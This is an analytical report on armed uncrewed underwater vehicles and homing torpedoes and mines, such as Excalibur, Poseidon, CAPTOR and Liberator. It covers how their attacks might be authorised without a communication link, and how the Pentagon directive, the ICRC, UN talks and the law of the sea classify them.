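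Britain's Excalibur is a single experimental vehicle, 12 m long and weighing 19 tonnes. The Royal Navy took it over in December 2025 (Barton, *UK's Submarine Delivery Agency hands Excalibur XLUUV over to Royal Navy*). In July 2025, operators in Australia, more than 10,000 miles from its home port, had controlled it in British waters, and the Royal Navy (2025) reports communicating with it while it was submerged. Satellites and cables can carry a message around the world in well under a second, but getting it to a submerged vehicle still requires sound or an antenna at or near the surface.

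China showed the AJX002 vehicle at a military parade in September 2025. Furgolle describes it as around 20 m long and just over a metre in diameter, and as one of several extra-large types the Chinese navy has developed. China has not published its range or payload. Russia operates unarmed survey vehicles such as the Harpsichord, but its best-known programme is Poseidon, a nuclear weapon.

| Vehicle | Length | Endurance | Weapons | Status in late 2026 |
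|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orca (United States) | About 26 m | Up to 6,500 nautical miles, surfacing to recharge | Mines and seabed torpedo launchers in development | Late and over budget; test vehicle delivered in 2023 |
| Ghost Shark (Australia) | About that of a school bus | Undisclosed | Strike role planned, weapons undisclosed | In production |
| Excalibur (Britain) | 12 m | Undisclosed | Has fired one exercise Mk 48 | Experimental |
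| AJX002 (China) | About 20 m | Undisclosed | Undisclosed | Shown in public in 2025 |
| Poseidon (Russia) | 22 m | Nuclear reactor, perhaps 10,000 km | Nuclear warhead | In testing |

### The Mk 48 firing from Excalibur

On 13 September 2026, at a British test range near Kyle of Lochalsh in north-west Scotland, the British drone submarine Excalibur fired an American Mk 48 torpedo. The trial was part of AUKUS, the security partnership between Australia, Britain and the United States. The British government called it a "live firing", but the weapon was an exercise torpedo, according to *British drone submarine fires torpedo off Scotland* (Allison, 2026).

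The trial tested whether an American torpedo would work in a British vehicle. Engineers had to make the torpedo fit, connect it electrically and get two sets of software to exchange data. The firing showed that all three worked, according to Naval Today's *UK's uncrewed submarine fires torpedo in historic AUKUS trial* (2026). The US Navy approved the project in February 2026 (Rafidiarimanda, *The first Signature Project under Pillar 2 making headway*, 2026), and the experiment took only three weeks.

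Shephard's *AUKUS heavyweight torpedo test raises questions over future armed UUV requirements* calls the torpedo a Mod 4, while Rafidiarimanda, citing the website Navy Lookout, calls it a Mod 7. The Mod 7 is more likely, because the British government described the torpedo as a joint American and Australian development, and the two countries developed the Mod 7 together.

The two navies have not disclosed who gave the command to fire or what link carried it. A person may have sent it by cable, radio or sound, or Excalibur may have fired at a programmed time and place. Shephard reports that engineers fitted a management system to "fire and control" the torpedo. That suggests equipment aboard Excalibur could send the torpedo data after launch, but not that a person was supplying the data. Communicating with a vehicle is also much easier on a test range in home waters than on patrol.

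A submarine crew launches a torpedo and also estimates where the target is and how it is moving. The Mk 48 directs itself towards a target based on this estimate, called a targeting solution, according to DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing. On an uncrewed vehicle, either the software has to produce the estimate or somebody ashore has to send it. The navies presented the September trial as a test of interfaces, so it is not evidence that Excalibur can find a target and aim at it.

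Project Cutlass, the next phase, will use Anduril's Dive-XL. Naval Today reports that the project will cover payload integration, command and control, and tactical scenarios. Command and control includes who may order an attack and how the order reaches the vehicle, so Cutlass should have to address the question the Excalibur trial left open. The answer could spread widely, since the three AUKUS countries agreed in May 2026 to develop payloads that would fit one another's vehicles, as Barrett reports.

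### Ukraine's claimed attack at Novorossiysk

On 15 December 2025 Ukraine's security service, the SBU, said its Sub Sea Baby underwater drones had hit a Russian Kilo-class submarine in the port of Novorossiysk and put it out of action. The SBU released a video of an explosion beside a moored submarine. Russia's Black Sea Fleet said the attack had failed and had damaged no ship or submarine. Later satellite images showed damage to the quay near the submarine's stern, but could not show whether the hull was intact below the waterline.

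An explosion almost certainly took place, but its effects are disputed. Rafidiarimanda treats Ukraine's use of underwater drones in combat as established, and mentions it to put the AUKUS "first" in perspective.

Ukraine has not explained how the drones navigated into the harbour or whether anyone was steering them. A moored submarine is about the easiest target for a weapon without a communications link, because it stays still. Planners can find its berth from a satellite image or an agent's report, and the drone then only has to reach a set of coordinates. It does not have to recognise a Kilo by sound, which would be difficult with the submarine's engines off. Getting through a harbour entrance without satellite positioning is hard, though, so the drones may have surfaced or trailed an antenna for part of the journey.

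If the attack worked this way, people selected the target and the Sub Sea Baby only navigated. It would then not be an autonomous weapon as the Pentagon and the ICRC define the term, however long it travelled without instructions.

### Finding a ship that has moved

Ships at sea are much harder to attack than ships in port. Suppose a vehicle surfaces and receives an order to sink a frigate that a patrol aircraft last reported 12 hours ago. At 15 knots, the frigate may be anywhere within 180 nautical miles of that position, an area of about 102,000 square nautical miles, or nearly the size of Germany. A vehicle doing 5 knots that could detect the frigate 5 nautical miles to either side would need 85 days to search that area once, and the frigate would not stay inside it that long.

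If the aircraft's crew knew the frigate's course to within 15 degrees either way and its speed to be between 13 and 15 knots, the area would fall to about 2,100 square miles. If the latest information were only three hours old, the full circle would have a radius of 45 miles and a sixteenth of the area. But to get reports at that rate, the vehicle would have to surface four times as often.

Speed is a further difficulty, since most underwater vehicles cruise at between 5 and 10 knots and cannot chase a frigate. A slower vehicle can meet a ship only if it starts somewhere ahead of it. The greatest angle θ between the ship's course and the direction from the ship to the vehicle is given by

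sin θ = v / V

where v is the vehicle's speed and V is the ship's. At 5 knots against 15, the vehicle has to be within 19 degrees of the ship's bow. At 10 knots it has 42 degrees. The torpedo's own range widens these limits, but only for a vehicle that is already fairly close.

A navy that wants to use such a vehicle against shipping therefore has to send it where ships will pass, such as a strait or the approach to a port, and leave it there, much as it would a mine.

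### Ways to authorise an attack

Unlike a mine, a waiting vehicle can contact an officer before it attacks. When it detects a likely target by sound, it can raise a mast, photograph the ship and send the picture by satellite. If the exchange takes 20 minutes, a ship at 15 knots will have moved 5 nautical miles. Quwa gives the Mk 48's range as 12 to 21 nautical miles, so the ship may well still be within range when the reply arrives. The officer can see the target, which no long-range acoustic link would allow, and will know whether the war has ended.

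Having an officer order each attack when the vehicle surfaces preserves more human control than any other method, but it is also the most dangerous for the vehicle, which has to raise a mast and transmit close to an enemy warship. An enemy can prevent the attack by jamming the satellite link. The method is also of little use against submerged submarines, because a camera above the surface cannot see them and the officer would again have to judge a machine's report of a sound.

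A commander can instead name a particular target before the vehicle leaves. This works well for a moored ship or an oil platform, which can be identified by its location. To attack a ship under way, the vehicle would have to recognise it among other traffic, and the civilian tests of sound recognition give little reason to rely on this. The vehicle could use a camera to read a hull number in daylight, but if it were close enough to do that, it could often also send the picture ashore.

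The third method is to allow attacks on a class of target within an area, as the Navy did with CAPTOR. This can lead to the same errors already described for mines, and a vehicle can also stray out of its area because, unlike a moored mine, it has no anchor and relies on an estimate of its own position. If that estimate may be off by 2 miles after ten days, the commander has to draw the permitted area at least 2 miles inside the real boundary, or the vehicle may attack a ship in neutral waters.

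A vehicle that surfaces can receive an order cancelling its permission to attack. A navy could also make that permission expire after, for example, 24 hours unless someone renewed it when the vehicle surfaced. If a ceasefire began or the link failed, the vehicle would stop attacking within a day, even if it received no message. A mine with a 30-day timer could keep attacking for up to a month. However, an enemy could disarm the vehicle by jamming it for a day, so a navy expecting heavy jamming would be tempted to allow a longer period. No navy has published which of these rules it would use.

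The last method is for the vehicle to lay mines and leave. It has to navigate accurately but doesn't have to select a target, so its software can be fairly simple. Any error in the vehicle's position also becomes an error in the chart later needed to clear the minefield. Quwa reports that Turkey has tested part of this method with an uncrewed surface vessel, which laid MALAMAN influence mines under remote control and then fully autonomously.

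Liberator would take this method further. Quwa reconstructs the programme from budget documents as a container that Orca would place on the seabed weeks or months before it was needed. After Orca left, the container would fire Mk 48 torpedoes at surface ships and submarines. At a range of 21 nautical miles, one launcher would cover nearly 1,400 square nautical miles of sea. The Navy expects to decide on production during fiscal 2027 and plans a demonstration at sea late that year.

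Liberator resembles CAPTOR but has a heavier torpedo and a longer range. The longer range makes identification harder, because more vessels pass within it and the most distant are the hardest to classify. The Navy has declined to comment on the programme, and nobody outside it seems to know whether an officer will be able to switch a launcher on, veto an attack or shut the system down. Those details matter more for human control than whether a crewed or an uncrewed vessel placed the launcher.

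### Poseidon

Poseidon is a nuclear-powered torpedo with a nuclear warhead, large enough that people often class it as an uncrewed vehicle. Russian television showed a page of plans for it in November 2015, and President Putin announced it in March 2018. Furgolle reports that it is 22 m long and apparently uses a reactor cooled by liquid metal. Analysts commonly estimate a range of about 10,000 km and a speed of about 70 knots. In October 2025 Putin said that a submarine had launched one and that its reactor had run for the first time, but Russia published no data from the test.

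A 10,000 km journey at 70 knots takes about 77 hours. A ballistic missile takes around half an hour, so being able to recall one would rarely matter. In three days, two governments could agree a ceasefire, or one of them could discover that the attack it was answering had never happened.

Russia has not said whether it could recall a Poseidon torpedo. At 1,000 m, a depth often given in published estimates, even a 76 Hz radio signal would have lost about 300 dB, far too much for any receiver. An acoustic message would have to be detected over the noise of the torpedo's own motion. A recall is still physically possible, because Poseidon could slow down and rise at set times to listen for a short coded order, and Russia has a transmitter for such low frequencies. However, the torpedo would need a long trailing antenna and would be easier to find and attack while it listened.

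Analysts mostly infer whether Poseidon can be recalled from its purpose. They generally see it as a weapon of retaliation that American missile defences could not stop. A weapon that has to arrive even if the government that launched it no longer exists cannot depend on further messages from that government. An enemy who obtained the recall code could also turn every Poseidon back. Britain left an external lock off its submarine missiles for a similar reason. These arguments make a recall system seem unlikely, but they are not evidence of how Russia built the torpedo, and Russian leaders may have wanted a way to change their minds.

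Furgolle thinks the designers of Poseidon's reactor probably meant it for short bursts of use. This counts against the scenario some commentators imagine, in which Poseidons wait off an enemy coast for months until an order comes. If he is right, somebody would have to decide at launch to use the weapon, with no later chance to reconsider.

The Pentagon's 2018 Nuclear Posture Review called Poseidon an "autonomous torpedo". If the target is a city, the people who launch it choose the coordinates, and only its navigation is autonomous. Putin also named aircraft carrier groups as possible targets. A carrier moves, so Poseidon would have to search for it and recognise it after a long journey, and its own speed would make its sensors much less effective. If it mistook another ship for the carrier, it would set off a nuclear explosion in the wrong place.

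### Whether the missing link made vehicles autonomous

Poor underwater communication explains much about how these vehicles navigate. When operators could keep a connection, they usually did. In the 1950s, operators sent commands by sound to an American research vehicle, although it could run for only four hours. The offshore oil industry still steers many of its underwater robots through a cable, which carries live video but limits the robot's range. Vehicles that had to travel farther than a cable could reach, such as ocean gliders, steered themselves between surfacings.

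Ukraine's Magura surface drone attacks ships of the same Russian fleet in the same sea as the Sub Sea Baby. Furgolle describes the Magura as remotely operated. Its antenna is above the water, so a person can steer it all the way to the target. Nobody could steer a deeply submerged drone that way without a cable. Ukraine has not disclosed how it controls the Sub Sea Baby, which weakens the comparison.

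The limits of underwater communication explain much less about target selection so far. Navies have operated underwater vehicles out of contact for decades, but there is no confirmed case of one choosing a ship and attacking it. The AUKUS partners have worked on communicating with Excalibur from the other side of the world, and they plan more work on command and control. They seem more interested in restoring contact than in operating without it. Liberator may prove an exception, but it derives from mines, which selected their own targets even where a cable was available.

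Navies also choose to operate where communication is bad. A surface drone with a satellite link would often let an officer see the target and approve the attack, but the enemy can see the drone. Putting the weapon under water hides it but also cuts it off from the officer.

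## How rules on autonomous weapons treat torpedoes and mines

CAPTOR fits the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon, but the Pentagon's rules for such weapons do not apply to it because they exclude mines. Those rules are in Directive 3000.09, which dates from 2012. According to Human Rights Watch (2023), which campaigns for a treaty, no country had previously published such a detailed policy. The definitions under discussion at the UN are broader but not yet law. Separately, naval lawyers disagree about whether an armed uncrewed vehicle is a warship, a torpedo or a mine.

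### What the American directive excludes

Three of the exclusions in the latest published version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), matter under water. They cover unguided munitions, which presumably include torpedoes that only hold a set course; munitions that an operator guides manually, such as wire-guided ones; and mines. The original version, the Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2012), also excluded all three.

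The directive doesn't define "mines". The Navy calls both CAPTOR and Hammerhead mines, so both presumably fall outside the policy. But the directive covers "guided munitions that are capable of automated target selection", and each of these mines contains a homing torpedo. An official could argue that the policy applies to the torpedo once it leaves the capsule. The exclusion would then have little effect on such mines, since they attack only by releasing the torpedo.

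The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons excludes mines, which frees them from several demanding requirements. An autonomous weapon must finish its attacks within a time and area that match the commander's intentions, or else stop or ask an operator. The limit on area was added in 2023. Scharre, who led the drafting of the 2012 directive, explains in *NOTEWORTHY* (2023) that the Pentagon therefore cannot field autonomous weapons that are unbounded in time and geography. A moored mine stays in one place, but the directive does not stop the Navy from leaving it armed for years.

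The directive gives no reason for excluding mines. The drafters may have thought that existing treaties and policies already covered them. Mines remain subject to the law of war, and the exclusion should not exempt them from the Pentagon's legal reviews of new weapons, because separate directives require those reviews.

The exclusion of wire-guided munitions is hard to apply to the Mk 48 torpedo, which has both a wire and a homing system. Read literally, the policy would begin to apply mid-run, when the wire broke. Officials more likely classify the torpedo by its intended use, which is the directive's criterion for which weapons need special approval.

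### Why a homing torpedo counts as semi-autonomous

Under the directive, a semi-autonomous weapon is one intended to attack only individual targets or "specific target groups" that an operator has selected. This includes homing weapons that find their target after launch, provided the crew uses tactics that make it as likely as possible that the only targets in the seeker's "acquisition basket", the area where it can detect something, are the ones the operator selected.

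The classification therefore depends on how the crew uses the torpedo. The same T5 would be semi-autonomous if a captain fired it at an escort sailing alone, but autonomous if he fired it into a busy strait in the hope that it would find a target.

The condition is harder to meet at long range. A 40-knot torpedo that switches on its seeker after 10 km has been running for about eight minutes. A merchant ship at 15 knots moves 3.7 km in that time, so one that was well clear when the crew fired could be inside the basket when the seeker starts. If the torpedo runs 21 nautical miles first, the merchant ship has 31 minutes and can move almost 8 nautical miles. The directive sets no minimum probability, so a crew that has done its best meets the condition even if the probability is low.

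The 2023 version of the directive also defines a specific target group, which Scharre considers its most significant clarification. A particular flotilla of enemy vessels qualifies, but a general class of targets or a particular model does not. CAPTOR was designed to attack a general class, submerged submarines, so it would be an autonomous weapon rather than a semi-autonomous one if the directive covered mines.

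The definition is less clear about a group that breaks up. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes a drone swarm sent against a formation of tanks that scatters before the swarm arrives. It is unclear whether the drones may then hunt for single tanks that supposedly belonged to the formation. At sea, the gap between the order and the attack could be much longer. A vehicle sent against four frigates at noon might find one frigate that evening, and it would have to recognise the individual ship to know whether it was one of the four. The civilian tests of sound recognition suggest that the vehicle would often be unable to do this.

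### Vehicles that lose contact

Under the 2012 directive, if communications failed or degraded, a semi-autonomous weapon on an uncrewed platform could engage only targets that an authorised person had already selected. A vehicle sent to sink a named frigate could still attack that frigate after losing its satellite link, but could not choose a different ship.

The Pentagon dropped this rule in 2023. The new version instead exempts a semi-autonomous weapon from senior approval only if it has no mode in which it is intended to work autonomously. Scharre reads this as clarifying that any weapon with an autonomous mode needs review.

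The change makes less practical difference than it appears to, because under both versions a vehicle designed to choose its own targets when its link fails needs approval from senior officials. The 2012 rule was a condition for avoiding that approval, so officials could already have approved a vehicle that did not meet it.

But the old rule required engineers to design against a particular behaviour, whereas the new one depends on what they intended. Suppose a software fault made a vehicle choose targets whenever it lost contact. Its design would have broken the 2012 rule, but under the 2023 version the fault would count as a "failure". The directive lists degraded communications and jamming among the causes of failures, and it requires the Pentagon to reduce the resulting unintended attacks only to "acceptable levels" while still carrying out the mission.

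The old rule also treated a lost link as exceptional, but a submerged vehicle normally has no link, so the rule would have applied for most of every voyage.

Other parts of the directive also depend on communication with the weapon. A weapon that cannot finish an attack within its limits must stop or get more input from an operator, and a deeply submerged vehicle can usually only stop. The 2023 version lets supervised autonomous weapons defend uncrewed vessels without senior approval, provided an operator can intervene before unacceptable damage occurs. A submerged vehicle could hardly meet that condition. An enemy torpedo 2 km away would reach it in about 97 seconds at 40 knots, while an acoustic message to an operator 50 km away and the reply would take 67 seconds to travel through the water.

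### The same attack in different categories

Suppose the US Navy wants to attack any enemy submarine that enters a certain strait during the next 30 days. It could send an uncrewed vehicle to wait there with torpedoes, or have the vehicle lay encapsulated torpedo mines and leave. The directive would cover the waiting vehicle but not the mines, even though both methods could use the same sensors, signatures and torpedoes.

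| Weapon and use | Probable category under the 2023 directive | Senior approval |
|---|---|---|
| Torpedo steered by wire | Excluded as manually guided | No |
| Homing torpedo fired at a chosen ship | Semi-autonomous | No |
| Homing torpedo meant to search an area for any ship | Autonomous | Yes |
| Encapsulated torpedo mine | Excluded as a mine | No |
| Vehicle that attacks only ships an officer has selected | Semi-autonomous | No |
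| Vehicle that selects any enemy submarine it detects | Autonomous | Yes |

Senior approval means that three high officials must agree before formal development begins, and three must agree before the weapon enters service. The Navy would need approval again if it later gave the vehicle a substantially different set of targets, but it could load new signatures into a mine without that review.

The exclusion also gives the Navy a reason to call new weapons mines. Liberator, the planned seabed launcher for Mk 48 torpedoes, could be classed as either an encapsulated mine with a larger torpedo or an uncrewed armed platform. The label hardly matters if an officer has to approve each shot, because the launcher would then be semi-autonomous. But if the launcher selects its own targets, whether senior officials have to review it could depend on the label.

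The review has been less of an obstacle than it appears. According to Human Rights Watch, a Pentagon spokesperson said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to go through it. The Deputy Secretary of Defense can also waive it in cases of urgent military need. Congress has since required the Pentagon to notify it of any waiver and to report each year until 2029 on the lethal autonomous weapons it approves and deploys, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026). If these reports use the directive's categories, they will probably leave out mines.

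### The update due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed a memorandum, NSPM-11, that gave the Pentagon 90 days to update the directive and required yearly reviews after that, according to CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*. The deadline was 3 September, but no revised version seems to have been published by early December. The Pentagon may have missed the deadline, or it may have changed the policy without publishing it. The law requires it to tell the defence committees in Congress about a change within 30 days, but not to tell the public.

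Nobody outside the government can therefore say whether mines are still excluded. The published proposals for the update focus on other problems. A proposal in Just Security calls for a clearer limit on what counts as a specific target group. An article from CSIS, a Washington research institute, proposes that the definition cover command software that selects targets for other weapons. Its wording covers any "agent" that can select and engage targets once activated, including one built into a munition. CAPTOR would arguably fit that wording, but the article is about drones and the software that directs them, and does not propose ending the exclusion of mines.

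Congress is considering its own rules. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026), in the Arms Control Association's journal, describes a Senate committee's draft from June. The draft would write the existing review process into law and require weapons to allow human supervision, include a way to intervene or stop them, and give their controllers enough data to monitor them. A homing torpedo without a wire can meet none of these requirements after launch. The draft could therefore rule out weapons that navies have used since 1943, unless Congress keeps the directive's categories or accepts limits set before release as a form of supervision. The House version is shorter and leaves more to the Pentagon.

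### The Red Cross definition

The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) doesn't exclude any particular weapons from its definition of autonomous weapons. Its *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) describes them as weapons that "select and apply force to targets without human intervention". It adds that users probably won't know what these weapons will strike, or when and where. The same is true of a crew laying a mine.

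CAPTOR clearly fits this definition. A simple contact mine is harder to classify, because it explodes against whatever hits it and arguably selects nothing. The ICRC and SIPRI counted landmines as autonomous in a joint study, which suggests a broad reading of the definition. Homing torpedoes are also hard to classify, because the definition has no semi-autonomous category. When a captain aimed a T5 at one escort and it steered for a louder ship, both the captain and the torpedo had selected a target.

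Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic propose banning only two kinds of autonomous weapons: those that by their nature operate without meaningful human control, and those that target people. The rest would be regulated. Naval mines and torpedoes target vessels, so the ban on targeting people would presumably not apply to them, although most of those vessels have crews. Whether the other ban would apply depends on how much human control counts as meaningful. If choosing a mine's position, depth, target type and time limit is enough, a navy could keep CAPTOR under regulation. If someone has to judge each attack as it happens, CAPTOR and most influence mines would be illegal.

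Navies that own such weapons therefore have a strong interest in the definition. In earlier papers to the UN expert group, Russia proposed defining lethal autonomous weapons as uncrewed equipment other than ordnance. That would exclude torpedoes and mines but could still cover a vehicle carrying them, much as the American directive does. A government can defend such an exclusion by arguing that its forces have long experience with these weapons and that other law already governs them. The argument from experience is weaker for a new mine with new classification software, and the argument from existing law is weak for influence mines, which the wording of the 1907 treaty does not cover.

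### The UN draft

Under the UN experts' draft, an autonomous weapon has to "identify" its target as well as select and engage it. CAPTOR meets all three conditions. A magnetic mine that explodes under any large steel hull might not, because it reacts to a magnetic disturbance without identifying the cause. A rule based on this wording could restrict a mine designed to distinguish submarines from merchant ships but not one without that ability. Deleting "identify" would reduce the problem, although a government could still argue that the magnetic mine doesn't select a target.

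Some delegations wanted stricter rules. Reaching Critical Will, a disarmament group that monitors the talks, reports that at consultations early in 2026 one delegation called for a ban on unpredictable systems. Such a ban might have covered the T5 torpedo, because it reacted unexpectedly to noisemakers. But every homing weapon is somewhat unpredictable when an enemy uses a new decoy, so the rule would need to specify how much unpredictability it allows.

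The number of countries ready to negotiate on the basis of the draft rose from over 40 to over 70 during one week in March, according to WILPF, a women's peace organisation. The experts adopted their final report by consensus on 4 September, according to a United Nations transcript of their chair's later remarks to delegates. At the closing session, Turkey called the group's set of elements a "significant achievement" and a solid basis for further work, another transcript shows. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, describes the report as heavily watered down.

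### The November 2026 mandate

The Review Conference that followed in Geneva ended on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Løvold, who favours a treaty, recounts that early in the week a clear majority supported negotiating a legally binding protocol by 2028, and a dozen countries wanted to finish within a year. Løvold adds that Russia and the United States then weakened the proposal. In one version, the instrument would mainly clarify or codify existing law.

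At about two o'clock on the final morning, the text still called on states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By half past three, "elaborate" had replaced "negotiate", and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

The result still goes slightly further than the previous mandate. Since 2023 the experts' task had been to "consider and formulate" only the elements of an instrument (United Nations, 2025). They can now draft the instrument itself, but nobody has settled whether it will be binding or what it will contain.

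The mandate does not settle whether the instrument will cover torpedoes and mines. Because decisions require consensus, any one government can block a text that restricts its mines. The same UN convention's protocol on landmines excludes sea mines, which gives delegates a precedent for leaving them out again. If delegates only codify existing law, they will not close the gaps in the 1907 rules.

### Whether an armed vehicle is a warship, a torpedo or a mine

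In their 2020 article on the legal character of these systems, Nasu and Letts say an armed uncrewed vehicle could be classed as a warship, a torpedo or a naval mine. The classification affects who may use the vehicle and what its owner has to tell other countries.

The UN Convention on the Law of the Sea defines a warship as a ship that belongs to a country's armed forces, carries marks of its nationality, and has a commissioned officer in command and a crew under military discipline. Excalibur belongs to the Royal Navy, which could easily mark it and put an officer in charge, but it has no crew aboard. Lawyers who read the definition strictly conclude that a vehicle with nobody aboard cannot be a warship. Others accept a remote crew, because the requirement is meant to keep armed ships under the control of disciplined, accountable people.

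The second reading is persuasive for a vehicle that operators can direct, as people in Australia did with Excalibur, but less so for one that spends ten days submerged without receiving a message. An officer may still be responsible for that vehicle, but its supposed crew cannot do anything a crew normally does. A missile submarine on patrol may also be unable to reply to headquarters, but it has people on board to make decisions.

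A vehicle's status matters because, under a long-standing rule, warships are the only vessels that may attack enemy shipping. A vehicle classed as a ship but not a warship would therefore have no right to fire a torpedo. One solution is to treat the vehicle as a weapon belonging to the warship or naval command that launched it. The officer who sends the vehicle is then the attacker, like a captain who fires a torpedo.

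If the vehicle is a torpedo, the main additional duty is to make sure it becomes harmless once it has missed or reached the end of its run. This rule fits Poseidon and probably Ukraine's Sub Sea Baby, which carry their own warheads and are destroyed when they attack. It doesn't fit Excalibur well, because Excalibur could return to port and fired a separate torpedo, the Mk 48, to which the rule would plainly apply. It would also be unclear when Excalibur's own run ended.

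A vehicle that waits in a strait for weeks and attacks whatever matches its settings behaves much more like a mine than a torpedo. If the law treated it as a mine, its owner would have to warn shipping, record its position, make it harmless if control is lost and remove it after the war. Some of these duties would need adapting because the vehicle moves. For example, its owner could announce and record a patrol area, but not a fixed position. The 1907 rules on mines cover only contact mines, so the argument for treating the vehicle as a mine has to rest on the purpose of those rules or on the broader San Remo Manual.

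Immunity from seizure depends less on whether an underwater drone counts as a warship. When China seized an American underwater drone in 2016, the Pentagon called it a sovereign immune vessel, although it was unarmed and had no crew. Government ships on non-commercial service have immunity even if they are not warships, but a torpedo or mine is not a ship. The Law of the Sea Convention also requires "submarines and other underwater vehicles" to surface and show their flag when passing through another country's territorial sea, whether or not they are warships.

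Classifying a vehicle by what it is doing would avoid some of these difficulties. The same vehicle could count as a warship while an officer directed it and fall under the rules on mines while it waited alone to attack. But other countries could not easily check which status applied, because they would not know whether the vehicle had a working communication link. Its owner would also have a strong reason to call it a warship at all times, since a navy does not have to announce where its warships are waiting.

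## Whether the undersea precedent applies to jammed links

None of these rules settles what a weapon may do when an enemy jams a link that normally works. The undersea record suggests an answer, which runs as follows:

1. States have long accepted undersea weapons that attack without supervision.
2. They accepted them because no link was possible.
3. Jamming also removes the link.
4. States should therefore accept other weapons that attack without supervision when an enemy jams them.

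Nobody seems to have published the argument in exactly this form. The closest is a general defence of autonomous weapons by Robert Work, US Deputy Secretary of Defense from 2014 to 2017.

### Eight decades of use

*Principles for the Combat Employment of Weapon Systems with Autonomous Functionalities* (Work, 2021) argues that American forces have used such weapons safely and reliably for eight decades, starting with the Mk 24 homing torpedo in 1943. It holds that a person exercises enough judgement by deciding to begin a lawful attack, and that the weapon may then finish the attack alone, within limits on target, area and time.

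Work thinks supervising every step is often impractical. The CBU-105, an American bomb, releases 40 small warheads over a group of vehicles. Each warhead picks its own vehicle within seconds, so supervising them all would take 40 operators.

His best point is that commanders might go back to less precise weapons if every guided weapon needed an operator who could stop it. Nobody can recall an unguided bomb either, and half the bombs that American aircraft dropped on Germany in the Second World War fell more than 3,300 feet (1 km) from their targets.

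On this reasoning, it hardly matters why a weapon is out of contact. A mine and a jammed drone both pass the test if a person began a lawful attack and set adequate limits. Work's case is therefore stronger than the numbered argument, because it needs no claim about why navies went without a link. But it depends on the limits being adequate, and his examples show how much the limits depend on where the weapon is used.

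He describes three American weapons that could search for targets alone. CAPTOR and the Tomahawk Anti-Ship Missile of the early 1980s both entered service. If the Tomahawk found nothing at a ship's expected position, it searched the area the ship could have reached since launch. LOCAAS, a small loitering weapon, could fly 70 miles and search 62 square miles of land for missile launchers. It passed its tests but never entered service, because Pentagon leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high. A data link could have solved the problem, but it would have raised the cost and given an enemy something to attack.

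The Pentagon thus accepted unsupervised searches at sea, both under water and in the air, but refused one on land. Radio works in the air at sea as well as on land. Three weapons are a small sample, and Work's account of LOCAAS is brief, but the pattern fits the history of mines, which navies left to attack on their own even where they could have run a cable. The claim that states accepted these weapons because no link was possible is the weakest premise in the argument.

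### Acceptance or lack of attention

Sparrow and Lucas (2016) point out in *When Robots Rule the Waves* that the CAPTOR mine was in use from 1979 without significant international protest. They give three reasons not to treat this as approval. The mine stays in one place, so it threatens navigation less than a roaming weapon would. It attacks submarines, so sailors on the surface have little to fear from it. And it had not killed any civilians. They expect opinion to change sharply the first time an autonomous weapon at sea hits a merchant or passenger ship.

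UNIDIR had asked a year earlier whether CAPTOR's limited mobility explained the lack of concern, and left the question open. The 1907 treaty gives the idea some support, since it restricts drifting mines more than anchored ones. If people tolerated CAPTOR because it could not move, we cannot infer that they would also tolerate a drone, which can.

CAPTOR's clean record is also weak evidence of safety. There is no public record of a CAPTOR mine attacking a submarine in war, so it may have made no mistakes only because it made no attacks. Work's claim that the risk was extremely low rests on the mine's design and on where the Navy planned to lay it.

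Secrecy makes other governments' silence hard to interpret. Lawyers generally count a government's silence as acceptance only when that government could have reacted and had reason to. A government that did not know where the mines were, or whether any were live, had little to react to.

Homing torpedoes are much more firmly accepted. Many navies have openly carried them for decades, and no government seems to be trying to ban them. But a captain usually fires a torpedo at a particular ship, and it runs for only minutes. This precedent supports a drone that completes an attack a person has just begun, but gives little support to one that searches for something to attack.

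UNIDIR also warned that weapons people had come to accept at sea might be used elsewhere. It noted that surveillance drones were armed within years of their introduction, and that the United States had already adapted Aegis, a naval air-defence system, for use on land. Aegis is a mild example, because it still shoots at aircraft and missiles and its operators can take back control. The argument from precedent would extend the permission to attack unsupervised beyond the sea, which matters more than moving hardware.

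### Civilians at sea and on land

At the start of 2025 the world had about 112,500 merchant vessels of at least 100 gross tons, with some two million seafarers, according to the ICRC's *Waging warfare at sea* (2026). Fishing crews add several million more people. If the merchant vessels were spread evenly over the oceans, there would be one for about every 3,200 square kilometres. A town can easily have a thousand people in one square kilometre.

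Some parts of the sea are much busier than the average suggests. UNIDIR compares the sea with outer space, which is nearly empty except in the few orbits that everybody wants to use. A single mistake can also do more harm at sea than on land, because an attack on anyone aboard a ship endangers everyone aboard. A torpedo that hits a ferry may kill hundreds. Sparrow and Lucas add that merchant crews could stay in port for fear of even a very reliable weapon. About 80% of world trade moves by sea, so that fear could hurt people far from the fighting.

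Targets are probably easier to tell apart at sea. According to McLaughlin (2025), in *Some current (and enduring) challenges in the application and interpretation*, the law of naval warfare is mainly concerned with the type of vessel, and whether civilians have joined the fighting matters much less than it does on land. A frigate is a warship whatever its crew is doing, but a farmer on land can become a lawful target by picking up a rifle, and a camera may not be able to tell the rifle from a spade.

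Sparrow and Lucas think sonar and radar separate warships from civilian ships better than a machine's sensors can sort targets on land. The civilian tests of sound recognition suggest they were too confident about sonar. They accept that even a good sensor could misclassify neutral warships, surrendered ships and merchant ships carrying troops, as a mine's sensor could, and they add that it could misclassify ships too badly damaged to fight. A weapon could avoid some of these errors by attacking only ships that were firing, but it would then be little use for closing off an area.

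Most of these problems are worse on land, where people surrender one at a time and wounded soldiers lie among civilians. Sparrow and Lucas expect that if machines can learn to distinguish such people from lawful targets anywhere, they will do so at sea. Even an excellent undersea record would therefore show only that machines could handle the easiest case.

### How jamming differs from seawater

Seawater weakens everybody's radio signals, and engineers can calculate the loss before a weapon leaves port. Jamming, by contrast, depends on a transmitter with a limited range, which the other side can avoid, outlast or destroy. Both sides in Ukraine have also flown drones that trail an optical fibre to get around jamming, much as torpedo designers used wire to get around the limits of radio underwater.

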